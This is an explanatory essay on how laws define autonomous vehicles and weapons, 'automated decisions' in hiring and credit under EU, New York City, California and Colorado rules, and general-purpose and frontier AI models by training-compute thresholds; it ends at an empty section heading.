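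Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who had pointed out this drafting problem when California passed the statute, called Uber's argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable" in *Uber must follow California's laws* (Robohub, 2016). Companies test cars to develop or demonstrate autonomous capability, so a rule limited to cars that already have it would not cover the cars being tested. The statute also requires a person to monitor the car during tests, which would be strange if monitoring exempted the car from the law.

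Smith's conclusion seems right, though he slightly overstates the case. Uber's reading would still have covered a finished car that could drive safely by itself, even if the company tested it with a monitor on board. But it would have regulated the safest prototypes and exempted the rest, and it's hard to imagine a legislator wanting that.

Uber's comparison of its cars to Tesla's was a stronger argument. Smith distinguished the two companies because Uber was testing its cars on the road, while Tesla owners were using theirs for transportation, and because Uber called its cars self-driving. Those differences are real, but the statutory definition mentions neither.

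The DMV was already changing its rules when Uber launched. The California DMV's September 2016 draft, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), tied "autonomous" to SAE Levels 3 to 5. The final version dropped the "capability" wording for test vehicles, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018). It defined a test vehicle as one that drives itself but "requires a human test driver or a remote operator to continuously supervise" it. The definition therefore included the human monitoring that Uber thought excluded its cars.

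The current rules, adopted in April 2026, cover any vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Level 3 or above, even with a monitor on board. The DMV can use press reports as evidence of what a vehicle is. The statute still contained the phrase "capability to drive" in June 2026, as Legalfina's *Section § 38750* shows, although a bill from the 2017–18 session, on file at Legiplex, would have added vehicles at specified levels of automation. A company in Uber's position could now argue that the DMV's rules go further than the statute allows. In a separate challenge, the Teamsters union has sued to have the rules repealed, as Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

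### Tesla's two vocabularies

Tesla has sold "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver must always watch the road, and Tesla can sell them without an autonomous vehicle permit. But from May 2021 its website described a system "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

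If Tesla's cars could make the trips it advertised, they were autonomous vehicles and needed permits; otherwise, the advertising was misleading. The California DMV concluded that the advertising was misleading, and by November 2023 it had filed accusations against Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state.

Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and was violating the company's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

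The case went to an administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they regulate. Tesla failed to get the case dismissed in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge found both names misleading. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026), and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licenses for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before it would suspend the sales license.

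Tesla complied, and by February 17, 2026, it had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which is accurate only if "Supervised" is read as overriding "Full". The order concerned marketing, so the cars didn't have to change.

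On February 13, four days before the DMV announced that Tesla had complied, the company sued to overturn the decision. *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) reported that Tesla wants the right to use both old names again. The company mainly argues that the DMV never showed that any California customer was confused. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* (2026), buyers couldn't order or use the features without repeated warnings that the car was not autonomous.

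This is a reasonable reply, since people do learn things about a car that they can't learn from its name. But a name that needs constant correction describes the product poorly, and the DMV was concerned about more than confusion at the point of sale. It argued that the marketing led drivers to rely on the system too much. A driver can know that the manual requires supervision and still stop paying attention because the car is called self-driving. The DMV has promised to defend its decision in court, according to *Tesla sues Calif. DMV after agency called its autopilot deceptive marketing* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story.

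Customers have had less success than the regulator. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that let California buyers sue Tesla as a group, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported. The judges found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. They did not decide whether the advertising was false. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

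The driver-assistance label also has a disadvantage for Tesla. The company holds a California permit to test autonomous vehicles, but the cars in its Bay Area ride service still needed safety drivers at the end of 2025, according to its shareholder report, as summarized in IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026). Under the 2026 rules, a maker of ordinary cars must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Miles that customers drive with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) presumably don't count, because Tesla classifies that system as driver assistance.

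The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) reports that in August 2026 state regulators authorized Tesla to run up to 5,000 "fully autonomous vehicles" as taxis in the county that includes Las Vegas. Tesla isn't contradicting itself in law, since a driverless taxi and a family car with an attentive driver are different services. But a customer who reads about the taxis may misunderstand what the family car can do.

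### Weapons

Uber claimed that its cars were not "autonomous" because a human monitored them. For weapons, the US Defense Department takes the opposite view. Its Directive 3000.09, an internal policy revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop. A ship's gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself is therefore autonomous even if a sailor can turn it off.

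Under the directive, a weapon's classification depends on who chooses the target. If a pilot picks out a particular tank and fires a homing missile at it, the missile is only "semi-autonomous", although it may steer itself the whole way with nobody watching. This matters because senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't apply to mines, which explode without an operator nearby. Like Colorado's exclusion of calculators, this keeps a simple device out of a definition that might otherwise cover it.

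Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks run by consensus, so a single state can block a text, and by the end of 2025 they had not produced an agreed definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, and it considers mines a rudimentary example. In 2018, China proposed a much narrower category, limited to weapons that operate without human control for the entire task, cannot be stopped once started, and learn in ways that exceed people's expectations. Few armies want a weapon they can't switch off, so a ban limited to that category would restrict them very little.

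Britain's 2017 military doctrine similarly defined an "automated" system as one that followed a fixed set of rules and an "autonomous" system as one that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. No machine of the time came close to meeting the second definition, so the government could say it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons and still keep every weapon it had. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition was out of step with those of other governments. Language models now follow complicated instructions so well that the same definition might cover weapons that someone could build.

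Much of the argument in Geneva is about what counts as human involvement. Many states and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control". American officials have long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon, without intervening afterwards.

Suppose a drone identifies a truck as a target and gives its operator eight seconds to respond. The American directive classifies the drone as semi-autonomous if it fires only when the operator approves, and as autonomous if it fires unless the operator objects. But an operator who approves every request has no more influence over the strikes than one who never objects, and the directive sets no minimum time for deciding.

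## "Automated decisions" and how much human involvement takes a tool outside the law

Like a drone operator who approves every strike, a recruiter may invite everyone the hiring software recommends, and a loan officer may refuse everyone with a low credit score. Laws on automated decisions usually apply only if the software contributes enough to the outcome or the person contributes little enough, and the wording of that threshold differs from law to law.

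Five of these phrases are "solely" automated, "substantially assist or replace", "replace or substantially replace", "substantial factor" and "materially influence". Legislators and regulators have defined most of them in ways that change the order a reader would expect on a scale of how much the tool contributes to a decision.

### The five phrases

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. The regulation doesn't define "solely", but under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the word covers some decisions in which a person took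 part. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, so a token gesture isn't enough.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to get an independent bias audit of it every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That sounds much broader than "solely", but the city's consumer protection department narrowed it by rule. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgment. An employer is covered if the tool's score counts for 40 percent of a candidate's total and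 an interview and a work sample count for 30 percent each. If the score and the work sample count for 33 percent each and the interview for 34, the law normally doesn't apply.

California's privacy rules cover tools that "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, and they define "substantially replace" as using a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Despite the word "substantially", this is close to the European test. A 2024 draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a person's decision, but California's privacy agency dropped that phrase in 2025 after businesses objected. The rules also apply only to businesses above certain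 sizes, such as those with annual revenue over roughly $28 million.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making it. It defined a substantial factor as something an AI system generates that "assists in making" the decision and "is capable of altering" the outcome, which is broader than the ordinary meaning of a factor that carries a lot of weight. A score that a manager glanced at and gave almost no weight would have qualified, because it could have changed her mind.

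The same act excluded listed technologies, including calculators and spreadsheets, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Since the act covered only systems that were substantial factors to begin with, the list had no effect.

Colorado's 2024 AI act, which xAI had sued to block, was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). But Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on May 14.

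The replacement, Colorado's SB 26-189, has a two-part test for "materially influence". The tool's output must be "a non-de minimis factor" in the decision (*de minimis* means too small to matter), and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options. The bill also excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

Lawyers disagree about whether Colorado raised or lowered the threshold for how much a tool must influence a decision. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the old "substantial factor" test probably set a higher threshold, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new law's scope significantly narrower. Goodwin's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the two phrases, but the 2024 act defined "substantial factor" so that the mere capacity to change the outcome was enough. The new act requires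 an actual effect, so its test for influence is narrower. Goodwin's reading is stronger for the rest of the act, which covers software too simple to be AI and drops the old exemptions for banks.

The state's draft rules have since complicated the comparison. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two definitions of a de minimis factor. Standard 1 covered factors with only a trifling, trivial or incidental effect, and an output didn't become de minimis just because something else mattered more. Standard 2 covered any factor that is "not a substantial factor", and an output could be de minimis if independent information played a significantly larger role. October's interim draft adopted Standard 2, as Crenshaw notes with approval. The draft rules therefore bring back the word "substantial", which Colorado's legislators deleted in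 May, this time with something like its ordinary meaning.

### When a score is itself the decision

Under all five phrases, somebody has to identify the decision before asking how much of it a person made. The EU's Court of Justice addressed that problem on December 7, 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On that view, Article 22 didn't apply to SCHUFA, since it had decided nothing, and might not apply to the bank either if an employee had signed the refusal.

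The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also worried that applicants would lose protection if the score were only a preparatory step, because the lender making the final choice doesn't know how the score works, and the bureau, which does know, would owe them nothing.

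After SCHUFA, "solely" can describe how a company produced the score, even if a person made the final choice. A score can still fall under Article 22 when a loan officer has full authority to depart from it but nearly always follows it. The Court didn't specify how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A bureau whose score decides nineteen cases out of twenty is plainly covered, but a lender that gives income, savings and the score similar weight has a good argument that it doesn't rely on the score strongly enough.

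Colorado's new act leaves a similar gap between whoever runs a tool and whoever relies on it. The 2024 act defined "deploy" as "use". The 2026 act puts duties on anyone who "deploys" a covered tool but no longer defines the verb. In August the Colorado Department of Law asked the public who should owe the notices and explanations if a staffing agency runs the software and an employer acts on its output. (In *Mobley v. Workday*, American plaintiffs are trying to reach the maker of hiring software through discrimination law.)

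The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, in a bill separate from the AI Act amendments. The proposal keeps the word "solely" but loosens the exception for contracts, so that a company could use the exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Britain, which kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, went further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under that act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Companies may make most such decisions as long as they offer safeguards, including a way to get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

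### One thousand applicants

Suppose a company advertises a job and 1,000 people apply. Its software, which learned from past hiring records, scores every application and recommends the top 50 for interviews. A recruiter opens those 50 files, rejects two of them and invites the other 48. The remaining 950 applicants get an automatic rejection, and nobody opens their files.

| Law | The 950 nobody read | The 48 she invited | The two she rejected |
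|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered | Probably not | Probably not |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California's privacy rules | Covered | Not if her review was adequate | Not if her review was adequate |
| Colorado's 2024 act (never in effect) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Covered | Presumed covered | Disputable |

The New York row is uniform because the city's duties depend on the tool. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates for a job in the city must have the tool audited and notify every candidate.

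All five tests cover the 950, which may surprise an employer who thinks the process has a human in the loop. The company's lawyer would argue that hiring is one process, controlled by a recruiter who could have opened any file. But Article 22 protects each applicant individually, and no human made the decision about the one ranked 412th. The GDPR's recitals give online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example of what the article covers. The result is the same under California's test, because a recruiter can't analyze an output she hasn't looked at.

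In Europe, the dispute would be over whether the company may do this anyway. The data protection authorities' guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need automated sifting to draw up a shortlist, which would bring it within the contract exception. That need is harder to show with one thousand applications, because reading them all at three minutes each would take 50 hours, which is tedious but possible. Under the Commission's proposal, it would not matter that a person could do the work.

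California has a less strict rule for hiring. Businesses normally have to let people opt out of a covered tool or appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan notes that an employer need not offer either option if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The 950 would still be entitled to advance notice and, on request, an account of how the software used their data.

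The dispute over the other 50 applicants depends on how carefully the recruiter read their applications. Her two rejections show that she had the authority to disagree with the software, but little else. She agreed with it 96 percent of the time, which could mean that she was careful and the software was excellent, or that she was bored and skimmed. A lawyer would look for better evidence, such as how long she kept each file open and what notes she made. An employer could also test her by adding ten low-scoring applications to the pile without their scores and counting how many she invited.

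To deal with this uncertainty, both August versions of Colorado's draft rules presume that a score materially influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, if the decision-maker saw it or it determined which files she saw, and if the outcome matched it. The 950 meet all three conditions. So do the 48, but they have no adverse outcome to complain of and are owed only the general notice. The two whom the recruiter rejected don't meet them, because she went against the score, so they may have no right to an explanation or a second review, while the 950 have both. That seems right, since a person has already read the two applicants' files.

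The employer can rebut the presumption. If 300 of the 950 lacked a license required for the job, and the company had documented that requirement and applied it to everyone, then the missing license, rather than the score, explains their rejection. Under the interim draft, consistently applied cut-offs count as a rebuttal, according to Crenshaw.

Suppose the software gives no scores and only writes a paragraph summarizing each résumé. Colorado excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarize or organize information. In the signed act, this exclusion applies to information presented "for human review of administrative processing". Goodwin quotes the phrase with "or" in place of "of", which is probably what the drafters meant and would exclude many more tools. The Colorado Department of Law proposed treating any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" in a summary as an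 inference that can trigger the presumption. That wording would cover "strong communicator, may lack ambition", the kind of sentence language models readily write, but not "eight years as a pediatric nurse".

### What happened in New York

Local Law 144 is the only one of these tests with a published record of how employers applied it to hiring. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. Eighteen employers (about 5 percent) had posted an audit, and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted a notice to candidates.

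The researchers explain that the figures can't show that more than nine in ten employers were breaking the law. An employer that doesn't use a hiring tool has nothing to post, and neither does one whose tool counts for slightly less than the interview. Each employer decides for itself how much its tool counts and doesn't have to disclose or justify that decision, so a missing notice could mean that the company is breaking the law, is exempt from it, or has no hiring tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

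The audits that did appear were reassuring. They report *impact ratios*, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose the 1,000 applicants were 600 men and 400 women, and the software's top 50 had 36 men and 14 women. It selected 6 percent of the men and 3.5 percent of the women, so the impact ratio is 3.5 divided by 6, or about 0.58. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer that got 0.58 would also have had a strong reason to stop using its tool or to decide that it didn't "substantially assist" anybody. Readers can't tell from the published audits which explanation is right.

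The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144 – Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2025). The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

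A few more staff and a better helpline would fix only some of this, because people can't complain about something they don't know happened. Rejected applicants learn that software was involved mainly from a notice, which the employer may have decided it doesn't have to give. The gap between one case and 17 also doesn't prove 16 violations, because the auditors, like the students, were looking largely from the outside. Determining whether a company was covered would require seeing how it weighted its criteria.

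### The case for a narrow test and the case for a broad one

Businesses want a narrow test mainly because software is now used in nearly every decision. They argue that if the law covered every tool that assists a decision, notices that software was involved would appear everywhere and people would learn nothing from them. Crenshaw wants Colorado to confirm that the law doesn't cover programs that apply fixed rules written by people, such as "reject if the applicant has no license". The statute already excludes a simple spreadsheet that needs human analysis, but it has no similar exclusion for a dedicated program that applies the same rule.

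Colorado excludes general-purpose chatbots only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained that "configured" and "intended" leave chatbot makers uncertain, because customers may use a product in ways its maker never planned. For example, a recruiter who pastes résumés into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five intends to use it for a consequential decision. It is unclear whether her intention disqualifies the chatbot from the exclusion, and its maker would have no way of knowing about her.

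The Chamber's best argument is that the presumption applies to a trained recruiter who reads a file carefully and agrees with the software for her own reasons, just as it does to one who clicks "accept". Crenshaw says that this confuses correlation with causation and removes the incentive to have people review files properly. The first objection is correct, but the second is doubtful because the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter reviewed the file independently, which gives it a reason to arrange such reviews and keep records of them.

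Advocates of a broad test worry that if human involvement takes a tool outside the law, the cheapest way to comply is to hire one token reviewer to approve everything. Regulators in Europe and California have responded by requiring a reviewer with competence, authority and the relevant information. That excludes the worst cases, but there is evidence that it isn't enough.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. They tend to defer to a tool when it is wrong, and when they override it they often make the result worse. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the recruiter's case, in which 528 people chose candidates for a range of jobs with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations,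 or with unbiased ones, the participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, they followed that preference in up to 90 percent of cases.

These participants were in an online study and had no job to fill, so professional recruiters might do better. But they had the résumés and full authority over the choice, which is most of what California requires for human involvement. A test based on the reviewer's powers can therefore exempt a decision that the software largely determined.

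The New York record adds a practical argument for broad coverage. Only the employer knows whether a score outweighed the interview, or whether a recruiter really thought about it, so a narrow test that depends on those facts is very hard to enforce from outside. Colorado's presumption depends on the score and the outcome, which an investigator can check, and leaves the employer to produce the rest. This seems better, at least where the law's duties are light.

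Much of the disagreement comes from how heavy those duties are. Colorado's 2024 act, which combined a very broad test with yearly impact assessments and a risk management program, never took effect. The GDPR combines a narrow test with a near-prohibition. SB 26-189 keeps a fairly broad test but mostly requires notices, explanations and records. For the employer with 1,000 applicants, that means one public notice and about 950 explanations, most of which could share a template. Human review takes the most work, but the employer owes it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If one rejected applicant in twenty asked for it, the recruiter would have 47 or 48 more files to read, nearly doubling her work.

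At the October 26 hearing on the rules, groups from technology, banking and other industries still objected to the short time for compliance and to possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The rules the act requires are due before January 1, 2027, when the duties begin, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

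Colorado's privacy rules already let people opt out of automated profiling, and they sort decisions into "solely automated", "human reviewed" and "human involved". A company must honor an opt-out for decisions that software makes alone or that a person merely reviews. If a person is involved beyond mere review, the company may refuse the opt-out, but it has to give the customer certain information about the decision. Because even substantial human involvement reduces the company's duties without ending them, an employer gains less by exaggerating a recruiter's role. SB 26-189 didn't adopt these categories, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't settle how the two laws fit together. A Denver lender might have to classify the same loan officer's work twice, once by how involved she was and once by how much the software influenced her.

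## "General-purpose", "foundation" and "frontier" models

Laws on automated decisions cover a tool based on how people use it. The EU, California and New York also regulate some models regardless of use, so the laws on models need to define their scope by the model itself.

In everyday speech, "general-purpose", "foundation" and "frontier" are nearly interchangeable names for the large models behind chatbots. The terms blur three properties: *breadth* (how many kinds of task a model can do), *ability* (how well it does them) and *scale* (how much computing power its developer used to train it). The three usually rise together, because training a larger model on more text tends to make it better at most things. But a chess program can beat every human player and do nothing else, a cheap chatbot can discuss any subject but do it poorly, and a developer can use a huge amount of computing power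 on a training run that fails.

### Breadth

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by its breadth. The model must display "significant generality", competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and be something that companies can build into other products. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it unfeasible to define these models by a list of tasks and use scale instead. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. The threshold is based on recital 98 of the AI Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission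 estimated the computation used to train eight models of roughly that size. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its original examples, which universities and nonprofits had trained for research, weren't typical of the models the Act should cover.

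Parameters and computing power are only loosely related in the eight examples. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, took 7.5×10^22 FLOP and fails the Commission's test, although recital 98 suggests that it should count as general-purpose. A model with only 600 million parameters took 1.3×10^23 FLOP and passes.

The test gives only a preliminary indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes because it generates text, but the Commission says it is not general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well. A music generator that sings lyrics also passes, but is excluded because its abilities are similarly narrow. A small but unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it falls below the compute threshold, so its developer can't rely on the test to rule that out.

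California uses the researchers' term "foundation model" for something similar. Under SB 53, a foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed "for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This definition depends on what the developer designed the model to do, whereas the EU's depends on what the model can do.

Suppose a company trains a translation model on most of the public internet and sells it only for translation, but customers find that it also writes decent code and answers legal questions. In the EU it is a general-purpose model, whatever the company intended. In California the company could argue that it is not a foundation model because the company did not design it for generality. A model designed for generality that performs no task competently would fall outside the EU definition but could meet California's. So far the difference has little practical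 effect, because California regulates a foundation model only if it is also very large.

### Ability and scale

The EU has a second tier, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The test is therefore of ability relative to other models, and the European Commission says that the level will change as models improve.

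That test is hard to apply, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards don't help the provider's case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing a risk that still exists. The presumption ought to become easier to rebut with time. A model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP would probably have been among the most advanced in 2023 but would be well behind the leaders now.

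The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

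California defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Neither the developer nor the state can depart from this threshold in a particular case. The legislative findings refer to risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", but the definition doesn't mention ability.

New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) uses the same definition for models with a link to the state, but exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

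In both states, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish a short description of each new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses. Large ones must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments.

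Revenue is a poor measure of a laboratory's resources. A company that has raised $10 billion from investors but sells nothing has no revenue, so it isn't "large", even if it trains the world's biggest model. An affiliate's revenue would count, but an affiliate has to control the company, be controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. An investor with a minority stake usually isn't an affiliate.

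New York's act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, and sets a daily penalty for anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without one. The act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model", which presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. Someone who read the term literally might look for a second, higher threshold that doesn't exist.

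### Two federal orders

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023, regulated the "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's interim reporting requirements instead depended on the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

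The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated June 2, 2026, concerns the "covered frontier model" and gives no figure for computing power. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process to test their ability in cyber operations. Developers can voluntarily find out whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

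The order's definition of "frontier" has almost nothing in common with California's. A model trained with 10^25 operations that was very good at breaking into computers could be a covered frontier model under the order but not a frontier model under California law, while a model trained with 10^27 operations that had no hacking ability would be a frontier model only under California law. The order also gave the government's cybersecurity agency 30 days to issue guidance on access to tools including covered frontier models, but gave officials 60 days to decide what counted as a covered frontier model.

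### Counting the operations

The European Commission accepts two ways to estimate training compute. The first works from the model. For a standard language model,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is there because the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes

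6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25 FLOP.

The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is each chip's top speed, and U is the average share of that speed they reached. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 8,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second each might average 40 percent of it. Together they would do 3.2×10^18 operations per second and take about 87 days to train the same model. At that rate, they would reach the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models in under nine hours, its threshold for systemic risk in 36 days, and California's threshold in almost a year.

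Providers may use any method as long as they believe the result is within 30 percent of the true figure. A company could therefore report 9×10^24 in good faith for a model that took 1.1×10^25, which is over the threshold. California and New York give no such margin.

Deciding what to count is harder because a developer's work on a model includes much more than the first long training run, and the laws differ in how much of it they mention.

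| Stage | EU, for the 10^25 line | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private practice data, including samples the developer throws away | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a stronger model whose answers teach this one | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | Not counted | Not mentioned |
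| Safety testing | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the developer rewards good answers. Reinforcement learning has become a large part of the total, so it matters whether it is included. If the American laws don't mention an item, a developer will say that the list is complete, and a regulator will point out that the count "shall include" the listed stages, which leaves room for others.

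The guidelines also use "training compute" in two senses. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, while for the 10^23 threshold it means only the operations that directly adjusted the parameters. A developer that uses 7×10^22 FLOP to train a model and another 7×10^22 to generate private practice data has used 1.4×10^23 in total, but stays under the lower threshold because the compute used to generate data doesn't count toward it.

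An earlier version of New York's law, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also set a money threshold. A frontier model needed both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing for its final training run, valued at average American cloud prices when training began. Suppose a chip like the ones above rents for $2 an hour. It does 1.44×10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations cost about $139 million and the model is covered. If the price halves, the same model costs about $69 million and isn't covered. A money threshold therefore exempts more models as computing gets cheaper, even though their abilities stay the same.

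The money test did have the advantage that it would have covered a rich laboratory with nothing to sell, because it made a developer "large" once it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The amended act replaced both dollar tests with California's revenue test, and people who write about the two laws still confuse the tests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the old $100 million as annual spending, though the bill counted total spending. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart from the same think tank, labels the $500 million revenue test a "cost threshold".

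### Four models

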